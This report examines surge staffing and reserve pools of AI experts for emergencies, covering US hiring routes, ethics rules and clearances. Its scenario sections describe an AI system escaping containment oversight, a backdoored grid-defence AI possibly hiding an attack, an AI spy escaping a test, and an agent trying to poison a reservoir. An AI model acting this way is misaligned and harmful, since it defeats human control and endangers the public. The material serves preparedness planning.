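# Surge staffing and reserve talent pools for an AI crisis

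## What surge staffing is and when an AI crisis would call for it

Surge staffing means adding skilled people to urgent work for a limited time, faster than ordinary hiring allows. Armies call up reservists, health agencies send extra epidemiologists to an outbreak, and relief organisations keep lists of engineers and doctors who can fly to an earthquake. A similar arrangement for artificial intelligence would let researchers, engineers and other specialists keep their ordinary jobs and join an AI company, government body or research group in an emergency. It would help only if they could start useful work before the emergency was over. First, their employers would have to release them, they might need vetting, and they would have to learn the work, all of which takes time.

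### The crunch period

The main argument for surge staffing is that a team of the usual size might be too small for the crunch period, the weeks or months just before or during the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Safety decisions would be most urgent during the crunch period, and safety work, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit harm from them, might have to fit into a few months.

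An early paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), uses three hypothetical scenarios to examine how well the US federal government could detect and respond to a fast-moving AI threat. In the first, a company loses control of an AI system that speeds up AI research. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. In the third, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons.

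The loss-of-control scenario shows why a company might run short of people. Its newest model makes AI research ten times faster and proposes improvements to its own containment. These seem to work, but staff don't always understand why and can't reliably check them. The safety team asks for a slower pace so that oversight can catch up, but management refuses for fear that a less careful rival will get ahead. Within a few days to a few months, the system far surpasses the best human scientists. More reviewers would have helped the safety team with its backlog, but they would not have changed management's mind.

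Extra people look more useful in the theft scenario, at least before the theft. In that scenario, the developer does want to pause for at least a few months to find ways of containing its model. This is a research problem with a deadline, and the company has already decided to spend time on it.

A government would need people sooner. Wasil and colleagues describe a response in which the government, within 48 hours of the warning signs of runaway progress, halts development of the dangerous system, secures its weights and calls a meeting of AI experts and national security experts. Two days is too short to identify the experts, let alone hire them, so somebody would have to list them beforehand. Independent research groups have a different reason to want reserves. When a company announces that a system is safe or that a discovery is harmless, outsiders may want a judgement from people who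 work for neither the company nor the government.

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, including a government unit for AI emergencies, a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with company employees, auditors inside the companies, written plans with triggers for action, and regular drills. The recommendations emphasize permanent staff, planning and practice, and do not include a reserve of outside experts.

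All three scenarios were imaginary in 2024, but by the summer of 2026 some similar, milder events had happened. In July, models from the AI company OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

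The US government's capacity to respond has changed less than the threat. The US AI Safety Institute, which the 2024 paper relied on for testing, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put CAISI's budget in mid-2025 at $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. In 2026 the US government began planning a reserve of outside AI experts.

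### The cryptography findings of December 2026

An event in late 2026 gives some idea of what a call for help might look like. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now used on the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies told the US government before the announcement and withheld their methods.

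Three days before that statement, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect the US standards for these methods.

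The NSA and two other US bodies said in a statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and took the same view, according to a report collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). So the work was urgent, but there was some time to do it, and surge staffing has a chance in that kind of emergency.

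Two different jobs followed from it. One was to judge how serious a discovery is, which very few people can do, though they can work fast. In a related case, Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers a set of results on 16 November about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. These results are separate from the undisclosed weaknesses. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) appeared fourteen days later. The reviewers found that the new attack, applied to the current standards, needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. They advised organisations to carry on with the transition. They had also used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. The reviewers could finish in two weeks because they had spent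 their careers on the subject and needed no training.

The other job was the transition itself, which calls for far more people with more ordinary skills. The NSA instructs organisations to list every place where they rely on vulnerable cryptography, assess the risks, and then make repairs in order of priority. Firmware, the software built into devices, may be hard to update, and some equipment will need replacing. This work requires system administrators, security engineers and purchasing officers who know the particular network, and a lattice theorist would be of little use in it.

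Post-quantum migration is also slow. Operators can change a few settings immediately, but the rest will take months to years, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). Some steps must be done in order. For example, an organisation cannot issue new digital certificates before it has set up the authorities that sign them. Only 16 post-quantum implementations held the relevant federal certification in September. Extra staff can speed up an inventory but can do little to shorten the wait for certification, and an operator who uses them to rush the whole migration risks outages.

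Matishak and Martin report that the existing deadlines were 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Ordinary hiring may be fast enough to meet those dates. Anthropic and OpenAI have set themselves a much harder target, the first half of 2027, and a surge of engineers might help meet it.

Access to information may have been a tighter limit than the number of experts. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. He argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency was also considering whether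 to require security clearances for such sensitive work. A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. Getting one can take months.

One source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own research. The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists 21 members, at least five of whom hold posts in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany or France. A clearance rule could therefore shut out some of the people best able to help in a crisis.

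### Four ways to keep people ready

Governments and companies can choose among four arrangements, which differ mainly in what the experts do between emergencies and how firmly they have committed to respond.

A standing corps employs its members full time. They train together, know the systems they will have to deal with, and hold whatever clearances they need, so they can start within hours. The government pays their full salaries even in quiet years. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes an enlarged CAISI of this type, with 80 to 150 technical staff and a yearly budget of $67 million to $155 million, to give the president rapid assessments in an AI emergency. Under the memo's timetable, the centre would recruit those staff 12 to 18 months after the start, so a government would have to begin well over a year before a crisis to have the corps ready.

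A part-time reserve consists of people with other jobs who have agreed in advance to serve when called, usually with some training. The formal call is known as activation. A reserve costs less than a corps and can draw on people who would never leave a company or university permanently. But reservists' skills fade without practice, and their employers may want to keep them just when the reserve needs them.

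A standby roster requires even less commitment. It is a list of screened people who may receive a request and can usually refuse it. Rosters cost little and can be assembled quickly, but organisers can't be sure how many people will accept. The Cryptography Incident Review Group resembles an informal roster. The day before the lattice assessment came out, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's members serve in a personal capacity, and that its website gave no rule for choosing which incidents to review and claimed no formal authority. The group still produced the assessment, but the problem interested its members greatly and they could work on it from their own desks. It is unclear whether the same people would spend three months taking inventory of a government network.

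Finally, an organisation can pay experts a retainer, a fee for a promise to be available within an agreed time. Companies often buy help with computer break-ins this way. The contract can settle pay, confidentiality and response times in advance, which removes some of the delay. However, it covers only the tasks written into it. A consultancy can also sell the same experts to several clients, and may not have enough of them if those clients all need help at once, as they would after a discovery that affects everyone's encryption.

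### How many days of work a reserve can supply

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on delay. Suppose the delays run one after another: first the employer releases the reservist, then the vetting takes place, then the newcomer learns the job. Call the last stage ramp-up time, the time from a newcomer's first day to useful independent work. The turnout rate is the share of people on the list who actually serve when called. Then:

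useful person-days = people on the list × turnout rate × (length of crisis − days to release people from their jobs − vetting days − ramp-up days)

If the bracket comes out negative, the result is zero, since nobody can do less than no work.

Suppose a reserve has 100 people who have already passed vetting, 60% of them turn out, and the crisis lasts 90 days. If release takes 10 days and ramp-up takes 30, each of the 60 people who come has 90 − 10 − 30 = 50 useful days. Together they supply 3,000 person-days, or about 2,100 if they take weekends off. If they also needed 120 days of vetting, they would not be ready until day 160, which is 70 days after the crisis ended, so the reserve would supply no person-days during the crisis.

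| People on the list | Vetting after the call | Useful days per person | Useful person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 50 | 3,000 |
| 200 | none | 50 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 30 days | 20 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 120 days | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 120 days | 0 | 0 |

A longer reserve list helps only if the delays leave some useful time. When they do, each day an organiser cuts from the delays adds 60 person-days in this example. Running two delays at the same time also saves days. If vetting takes 30 days, the reserve supplies 1,200 person-days if vetting starts only after the employer releases the reservist, and 1,800 if it starts on the day of the call.

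The formula also shows why the two cryptography jobs suit different people. In a 14-day review, the invented reserve would have supplied nothing even without vetting, because release and ramp-up alone take 40 days. The lattice reviewers were able to contribute in that time because all their delays were close to zero. Over the 207 days from the companies' statement of 5 December to the end of June 2027, the reserve's 100 people would supply about 10,000 person-days if already vetted, and about 2,800 even after 120 days of vetting.

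These totals are too high because they leave out the work that experienced staff set aside to teach the newcomers, which can be substantial. They also ignore double-counting, which means relying on a reservist whose regular employer needs the same person in the same emergency. Suppose that 20 of the 60 who turn up in the 90-day crisis come from companies that are fighting the same problem. The reserve gains 50 useful days from each, but the companies lose each of them for 80, because neither side gets useful work during the ramp-up time. The companies lose 1,600 person-days of work on their own defence, so the overall gain falls from 3,000 person-days to 1,400. This was a practical concern in December 2026, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all hurrying to change their own encryption and would have had good reason to keep their security engineers.

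## The planned US reserve of outside AI experts

The idea of a part-time reserve of technology experts for the federal government predates the current plan by several years. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, proposed a civilian digital reserve whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year. That is about as much as part-time soldiers, who traditionally serve one weekend a month and two weeks a year. Since members would have worked every year, with or without a crisis, an agency that urgently needed help would have got people who already knew how it operated. A bill to create such a reserve came before the House of Representatives in 2021, but Congress did not pass it.

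The commission also warned that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were badly short of AI skills, partly because companies paid more and security clearances took a long time. The Institute for Law & AI found much the same in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report on how the government could bring in outside specialists within days or weeks. The report's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps, and the plan the government drafted in 2026 resembles it in several respects.

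### Seven imagined crises

The report describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. In the two defence scenarios, a company's public model works out secret details of American spy satellites from unclassified sources, and a military warning system raises false alarms while bypassing the required human checks. The two cyber scenarios involve a hidden backdoor in an AI system that defends the power grid and an AI spy that escapes during a test. In the other three, hackers publish a stolen model with strong biological design skills, an attacker uses a commercial model to create a new pathogen, and a drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to get it into a reservoir.

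In the power-grid case, operators notice small, unexplained changes in power flows, and their defensive AI has stopped reporting a type of intrusion that it used to catch. A hostile state has just invaded a US ally. The AI may be hiding an attack, but switching it off would force the operators back to older, patchier defences. Outside experts would search the logs, test the model for whatever triggers its odd behaviour, write checks that other operators can run on their own systems, and design a way for people to override it. Most of this work involves investigating an unfamiliar system, and it would probably take weeks.

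The Institute for Law & AI sorts the experts into eight kinds and lists which ones each scenario needs. The last column of the table shows how many of the seven lists include each kind. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses.

| Kind of expert | Typical work in a crisis | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test what a model can do and trace its failures | 7 |
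| Foundational research and safety engineering | Find out why a model misbehaves and how to control it | 6 |
| Multi-agent safety | Stop AI systems from colluding or setting each other off | 4 |
| Engineering and hardware | Monitor running models, undo changes, shut models down | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Find and remove backdoors | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or secret data | 4 |
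| Systems safety and governance | Check security measures against official standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security | Block misuse through apps and other products | 0 |

On this count, a small reserve should recruit model evaluators first. The zero for application-layer security is odd, because the pathogen scenario begins with a jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its safeguards. An appendix to the report adds a ninth kind of expert, security engineers, who protect data centres and stored model weights and would be an obvious choice after a theft.

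The researchers picked the scenarios partly because government-organised AI experts could help a great deal in each one, beyond what existing agencies can do, so the scenarios can't show how often a reserve would be useful.

### Where the experts work

Few of these people work for the government. CAISI had just over 20 staff when the Institute for Law & AI wrote its report. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI corps in 2024, but some have since left. The national laboratories, the NSA and the defence research agencies also have AI experts, though nobody knows how many in total. According to interviews for the report, the government has no comprehensive database of its cleared AI security specialists.

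Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ hundreds of safety and security researchers with first-hand experience of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). But many of these researchers are foreign nationals and cannot get a security clearance. The large cloud and security companies have a higher proportion of US citizens.

Federally funded research and development centres, such as the RAND Corporation and MITRE, are probably the easiest source of experts. They exist to serve government sponsors, and many of their staff already hold clearances, but they don't have enough people to fill a reserve on their own. University researchers are less likely to own company shares, and the academic calendar leaves them free for part of the year, though few have worked in an emergency. Nonprofit groups such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models, have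 the right skills but few staff.

People who know both AI and another field, such as biology, are the hardest to find. Interviewees said that specialists from two fields usually need longer than a crisis lasts to develop a shared technical language. Joint exercises before a crisis could reduce this ramp-up time.

### Three ways to hire them

The report compares three legal ways an agency could bring in outside experts without the full federal hiring procedure: borrowing them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, appointing them as experts or consultants, or hiring them under Schedule A, a set of exceptions to the normal hiring rules.

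| | Personnel Act loan | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can serve | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Anyone, including company staff | Usually anyone; one version is for university faculty only |
| Usual hiring time | 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Possibly short, but internal reviews can slow it | Weeks or months |
| Who pays | Agency and lender negotiate | Agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nobody | Agency |
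| Main weakness | Excludes companies | Cannot do the work of regular employees | Fastest version allows only 60 days a year |

All three routes allow an agency to hire people who work only when it needs them. The agency could therefore finish the months-long hiring process before a crisis, let the experts stay in their usual jobs, and call them in when the crisis began. A modest reserve could start this way under existing law.

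Each route would still cause problems during a crisis. A university can end a Personnel Act loan at any time, and it might do so just when it needs the researcher for its own response, so double-counting remains a problem. Consultants are not allowed to fill in during staff shortages, although a shortage is a likely reason for calling them, and an agency's lawyers may spend time deciding which tasks are allowed. The fastest version of Schedule A, for a "critical hiring need", might put someone to work within days or a couple of weeks, but the appointment lasts 30 days and can be extended only once, for another 30. A newcomer who needs 30 days to learn the job would spend half of the extended appointment doing so.

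One advantage of Schedule A over the other routes is that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, can add new exceptions to it without asking Congress. OPM could write one specifically for AI emergencies.

### The proposed reserve corps

The reserve corps described in the report would have a permanent central office to recruit people by skill, arrange their clearances in advance, handle ethics checks, and send reservists to the agencies that ask for them. This would also stop agencies from competing for the same few experts. Reservists would serve as special government employees. These are temporary appointees, paid or unpaid, whom an agency expects to work at most 130 days in a year. Their conflict-of-interest rules are somewhat looser than those for regular staff.

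The Institute for Law & AI suggests paying reservists ordinary federal rates during activation, or a higher scale if Congress approves one. Employers could make up the difference from their usual salaries. Reservists would also have job protection like that of military reservists, so employers could not dismiss them for serving. That would probably require an act of Congress, since an agency cannot impose such a duty on private employers by itself. Congress would also have to fund pay and training.

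Former officials warned the researchers that civilian reserves easily become confused, because members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge. The report therefore recommends regular exercises with the agencies, perhaps twice a year, and suggests holding them alongside the big AI conferences that many reservists attend anyway. Two exercises a year are a much lighter commitment than the commission's 38 days, so more people would probably agree to join, but they would arrive knowing less about the agency.

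The choice of host agency is harder, and the report does not make it. The White House has prestige, but a new president may drop its programmes. The Department of Energy has scientists and long experience of working with outside researchers, though responding to emergencies is not its main job. The Department of Homeland Security does have that job, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it ran. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, understands the subject best but has little experience of crises.

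### From presidential order to draft website

The government took up the idea in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. Section 5(b) gives the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve". Its members would come from outside the government and support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". OPM must coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security and consult defence, energy and intelligence leaders, among others.

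The order sets no size, budget or rate of pay for the reserve, and the reserve depends on money that Congress has yet to provide or that agencies can spare. A legal summary on Mondaq noted that the order also does not explain how the government will create the reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to "establishing" the reserve, which is more than the order requires. The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October, but OPM could have met it just by starting to plan.

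On 1 December, OPM briefly published a draft website inviting technology workers from private companies to join an on-call reserve. Wolfram (2026), in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, summarised a report by The Washington Sun, which had obtained screenshots of the site. The workers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, helping officials understand where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. An OPM spokesperson confirmed that staff had published the draft by mistake and said that it reflected the president's order.

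Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold a clearance when they apply, the reserve will exclude many people at AI companies who have never needed one. The government could recruit more widely if it arranged clearances for new members, but it would then have to wait for the clearances. According to the draft, members would probably become special government employees, and OPM was still working with ethics officials on conflict-of-interest rules.

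Much of the draft follows the 2025 proposal, but the experts' role looks narrower. In the proposal's power-grid scenario, outside experts examine the model in detail and help design its safeguards, while the draft describes people who give advice. Advisers need less access and training, so they could be useful sooner. A few good ones might be enough, though they would not relieve a staff shortage.

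Four days after the mistake, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses. The reserve was then still a draft, six months after the order.

### How fast the government hires technologists

OPM also runs the US Tech Force, which recruits early-career technology workers for two years of government service. Its progress gives a rough idea of how quickly the government can hire when it makes an effort. The programme began in December 2025 with a goal of 1,000 people in its first group, and about 500 engineers were at work by mid-November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

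The early months were much slower. OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April. By May it had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work, and about 60 had started by June. A 90-day crisis that began on launch day would have ended before agencies saw their first candidates. From June to November the pace rose to nearly 90 new starters a month, so some of the delay came from setting up a new programme.

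Of the 200 people hired, 10 were at work, which suggests that much of the delay came after selection. The Department of Energy's chief information officer complained that getting new people started takes a long time even after Tech Force has found them. Another official blamed the rules that favour military veterans in federal hiring. OPM told FedScoop that it was hiring as quickly as possible and would reach its goal.

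Tech Force is now also used for more specialised recruiting. Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* that the Pentagon launched its own drive within the programme in June. These programmes recruit people willing to take a government job, but a reserve needs people who want to keep their current jobs, so it has to deal with the conflict-of-interest rules.

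### Company shares, pay and later work

A criminal law forbids federal employees, including special government employees, to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. People at leading AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares, or in promises of shares over several years. Federal ethics officials count even the promises as a possible conflict from the day a person receives them.

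Only a few companies build frontier models, so a crisis at one of them could rule out many of the reservists with the most relevant experience. Suppose thieves steal a model from company A. A's engineers know the model best, but they could not advise the government on it because they have a stake in what happens to A. They could still work on the problem from inside the company. Engineers at a rival, B, know similar models, but they may also have a conflict of interest, since B's shares might rise if the government took A's model off the market. A might also refuse to show them its trade secrets.

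Wolfram reports that, according to the draft website, volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. This would protect the government from biased advice, but it leaves open what would happen to B's engineers.

Pay is a smaller obstacle for some people than for others. The 2025 pay limit for experts and consultants is about $630 per working day, while someone with a package worth $1 million a year makes about $3,800. The best-paid AI researchers make several times that. However, the law lets special government employees and unpaid experts keep receiving a salary from their usual employer, so a company engineer could serve unpaid without losing income. The employer would have to agree to pay someone who was away, possibly during its own emergency. An independent researcher with no salary would have no income while serving unpaid. Conflict rules also still apply to people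 who serve without pay. Dan Meyer, a lawyer, told The Washington Sun, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult."

Some restrictions continue after the service ends. Former government employees may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a research programme, in which they took a substantial part. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers read the rule more broadly and advise staff that they could not work on the same matter at all after returning. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this may be overcautious. Still, a researcher deciding whether to volunteer will probably listen to their employer's lawyers, and could then have to give up years of work on a matter after serving for only a week.

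### Possible remedies

Making reservists special government employees, as proposed, would mainly help with pay. They could keep their salaries, and if their company gave them promised shares early so that they could sell them, they might also keep the proceeds. Criminal law would still bar them from handling matters that affect their own finances. Selling the shares would remove that conflict, but few people would give up a large holding for a few weeks of service.

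An agency could also keep reservists away from any information or decision that involves their employer. This would work reasonably well in a crisis with many separate parts, such as replacing vulnerable cryptography across the government, but it would fail if the whole crisis concerned one company's model.

Ethics officials can sometimes waive the rules, but they decide case by case, which may take too many days in a crisis. They can't settle everything in advance, because whether a reservist has a conflict depends on which company is in trouble. But they could record each reservist's shareholdings beforehand and draft waivers for the most likely cases. They would then have a short list to check when reservists are called up, rather than a stack of new forms.

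Contracts avoid more of the difficulty because the rules on personal shareholdings generally don't apply to a contractor's employees. Setting up an open-ended contract takes several months or more, but an agency that does so before a crisis can then order specific work within weeks, or at most a month or two. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already buys goods and services for disasters this way. Agencies must still make sure that a contractor does not use the work to gain an unfair advantage over competitors, and contractors may not make decisions reserved for the government.

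The Institute for Law & AI also suggests that Congress let companies lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Defense Department already has a similar exchange with private companies. Critics of such loans fear that companies would gain influence over the agencies that regulate them. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the length of loans, requiring agencies to report them, and barring company staff from policy decisions. The change would make more people eligible, but their company shares would create the same conflicts of interest.

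No remedy makes a company's engineers independent judges of their own company's model. The government would probably do better to use people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres for that job, even if they know the newest models less well. Company engineers would be more useful where their employer has little at stake, such as when searching for backdoors in another firm's power-grid software.

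### The case for permanent staff

Some critics think the government is solving the wrong problem. Temporary advisers are a "band aid" and the government needs more than that, according to Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, who spoke to The Washington Sun. Wolfram notes that the administration has pushed thousands of technology workers out of federal jobs and that more than a thousand people have left the main cybersecurity agency. These people already knew the government's systems, and many presumably held clearances.

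Supporters of a reserve reply that the government could not afford to hire hundreds of AI specialists at close to company salaries, and that federal pay limits would probably prevent it from hiring them anyway. They add that because the field moves so fast, experts stay current mainly by working at its frontier. These are good reasons not to rely on permanent staff alone.

But a reserve can't replace permanent staff either. Federal guidance requires agencies that use contractors for sensitive work to have enough in-house expertise to judge the results, and the same need arises with reservists. Someone must also decide which questions to ask them, give them access to the right systems, and act on their advice. Suppose CAISI still had about 20 staff of its own when it called on the 100-person reserve from the earlier example, and 60 reservists came. Each permanent employee would have about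 three newcomers to look after while also dealing with the crisis.

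## Security clearances and other vetting

Reservists would need a security clearance before they could see anything secret. In the earlier example, vetting took 120 days after the call, so the reserve could do no useful work in a 90-day crisis. In 2026, contractors' employees waited on average more than 120 days for a clearance.

### How a US clearance works

The two main clearance levels are Secret and Top Secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), disclosing Secret information would cause "serious damage" to national security, and disclosing Top Secret information would cause "exceptionally grave damage".

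People can't apply for a security clearance on their own; a federal agency has to sponsor them. The agency must first decide that a particular job requires access to classified information, usually after it has made a conditional offer. A researcher who wants to be ready for a crisis therefore can't get cleared in advance on their own initiative.

The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire and usually gives fingerprints. Between April and June 2026, investigating agencies sent back 2.9% of applications for faults such as missing fingerprints, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The report comes from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting.

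After a first screening, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) usually carries out the background investigation. Its investigators check records and, for the higher clearances, interview the applicant's friends, neighbours and former employers. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, debt and drug use.

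A favourable decision makes the person eligible for access to classified information but does not yet grant it. As Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, the person must also need the information for the job, sign a secrecy agreement and attend any required briefing. Sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, requires a further approval, and some agencies add a polygraph test. An expert helping to trace a model stolen by a foreign state might well need access to such information.

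If the expert moves to a second agency, that agency must normally accept the existing clearance. But experts told the Institute for Law & AI that this can take weeks or months, even when the clearance is higher than the new job requires.

### Waiting times in 2026

The trade site ClearanceJobs reported that DCSA's latest averages for contractors' employees were 197 days for a first Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. The Top Secret figure consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. Hiring more investigators would therefore shorten less than half of the wait.

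The council's government-wide figures are lower. They combine Secret cases with other "moderate risk" cases and Top Secret cases with other "high risk" ones.

| Measure, in days | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, all cases | 197 | 243 |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January–March | 85 | 148 |
| DCSA investigation only, all cases, April–June | 57 | 82 |
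| Preliminary decision that someone may start work, April–June | 11 | 24 |

High-risk investigations between April and June took an average of 82 days, or 67 days if the slowest tenth of cases are excluded. AI researchers who have studied or worked in several countries may well be among those slow cases.

In 2025 the Institute for Law & AI estimated that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that Top Secret with compartmented access takes at least six months and often a year or more. The contractor averages fit those estimates. The government-wide figure for high-risk cases fell from 220 days in mid-2025 to 148 in early 2026, so the institute's range may now be too pessimistic for a straightforward applicant. But even if the government met its target of 75 days, a reservist who needed another 30 days to learn the job would be ready on day 105, 15 days after a 90-day crisis had ended.

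The improvement may not last. DCSA cut its pending cases from 259,000 in 2024 to about 101,000 in March 2026, but the number had risen to 121,000 by the next quarter. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a higher figure, more than 152,000. Data on vetting times are also unreliable. A December 2025 review by Congress's audit office found 86% of agencies' data on these times inaccurate, according to a job-board article, *What DCSA Actually Does*.

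Reservists called up in a crisis would join the same clearance queue as other hires. In September, CISA, the government's main cybersecurity agency, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta 2026). Officials could move AI experts to the front, but that might delay clearances for the permanent staff who would have to supervise them.

### Who cannot get a clearance, or would rather not

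The basic rules come from *Executive Order 12968*, issued in 1995, which limits clearances to US citizens. The one exception is that an agency with a compelling reason can give a foreign expert limited access for a specific project, but only if the government can investigate the past ten years of the person's life. The expert may see only what the government could release to their home country. That would presumably rule out a Chinese citizen helping to investigate a theft by China.

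The Institute for Law & AI notes that many of the country's leading AI experts are immigrants, but it does not give the share who are not citizens. That share matters because immigrants who have become citizens can hold clearances. If 40 of the 100 people on the earlier list were not citizens and were excluded, the reserve would supply 1,800 person-days instead of 3,000, assuming the same turnout rate and no vetting delay.

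Foreign ties do not automatically disqualify a citizen. Dual citizens can get clearances, and no country is blacklisted. However, applicants must report foreigners they are in close or continuing contact with and are bound to by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. A researcher with relatives and long-standing collaborators abroad could have many people to list, and investigators would have more to check.

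Drug use can also disqualify applicants. Marijuana remains illegal under federal law even where a state allows it, and current use is generally incompatible with a clearance. Past use is not always disqualifying, but use within a year of applying often is. The Institute for Law & AI's interviewees said that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, which they thought would exclude or discourage people in Silicon Valley in particular.

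The institute suggests that agencies agree on a shorter period of abstinence from illegal drugs for scarce AI experts, or grant more waivers. A common shorter period would work better in a crisis, because each waiver needs its own decision. Either change would mean judging AI experts more leniently than other applicants. Agencies still could not waive the legal ban on clearing people who are using illegal drugs.

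The council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through vetting. AI researchers with good jobs have less reason than most to persist, since the government might never call them.

### Clearing people before a crisis

The obvious remedy is to vet reservists early, and the fees are modest. In 2023 DCSA charged agencies $420 for a standard Secret investigation and $5,410 for Top Secret, or $5,845 with priority service. At the standard rate, Top Secret investigations for 100 reservists would cost about $541,000, roughly 5% of CAISI's yearly budget in 2025. This doesn't include the cost of deciding whether to grant each clearance.

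The law is a bigger obstacle, because the executive order lets agencies request clearances only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need" and bars them from clearing more people than they require. An agency could argue that reserve duty is such a need, especially if it had already hired the reservists to work when called. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*, presidential candidates can start the clearance process for prospective transition staff before the election, which is a precedent for clearing people whose jobs may never exist.

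Congress could remove the doubt by creating a reserve whose members get clearances in advance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes this in *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, partly because the planned reserve is based only on a presidential order and might not survive a new administration.

A clearance can also lapse. Access must end when a person no longer needs it, although eligibility lasts longer. Former government employees can regain access without a full new investigation for up to two years after leaving, if their last investigation is no more than five years old. A contractor's employee who has had no access for more than 24 months needs a new clearance, though officials may grant it fairly quickly. A reservist cleared in January 2027 but first called up in March 2029 could therefore face another wait. Regular exercises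 with classified material would probably prevent this and would also give reservists practice they need.

Continuous vetting helps keep clearances current by using automated record checks to alert officials to possible problems. In June 2026 DCSA stopped offering the periodic reinvestigations that these checks replace. But alerts need follow-up, and the number of cases in which DCSA had to investigate one rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. Contractors complain that they can't tell how long a case will take and that an open case can stop an employee from moving to a new programme. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that DCSA is collecting more information on the problem. A reserve office would need to check for open alerts regularly, or it might discover them only on the day of activation.

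### Faster access during a crisis

An interim clearance lets someone start work after a first review, while the full investigation continues. It can save several months, and one interviewee told the Institute for Law & AI that the Defense Department had cut the wait to days or weeks. The government accepts more risk, since it shares secrets before it has finished checking the person. Some agencies limit that risk by restricting interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

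The preliminary decisions in the table are even faster, and about 80% of new workers start before their vetting is complete. However, permission to start a job does not include access to classified files, so the times of 11 and 24 days are mostly relevant to unclassified work.

An agency head can give emergency access to people who would not otherwise qualify if this is needed to respond to an imminent threat or defend the country. This could bring in a few indispensable experts within days, but it would be a poor way to admit a hundred people because officials would have to trust each of them with almost no vetting.

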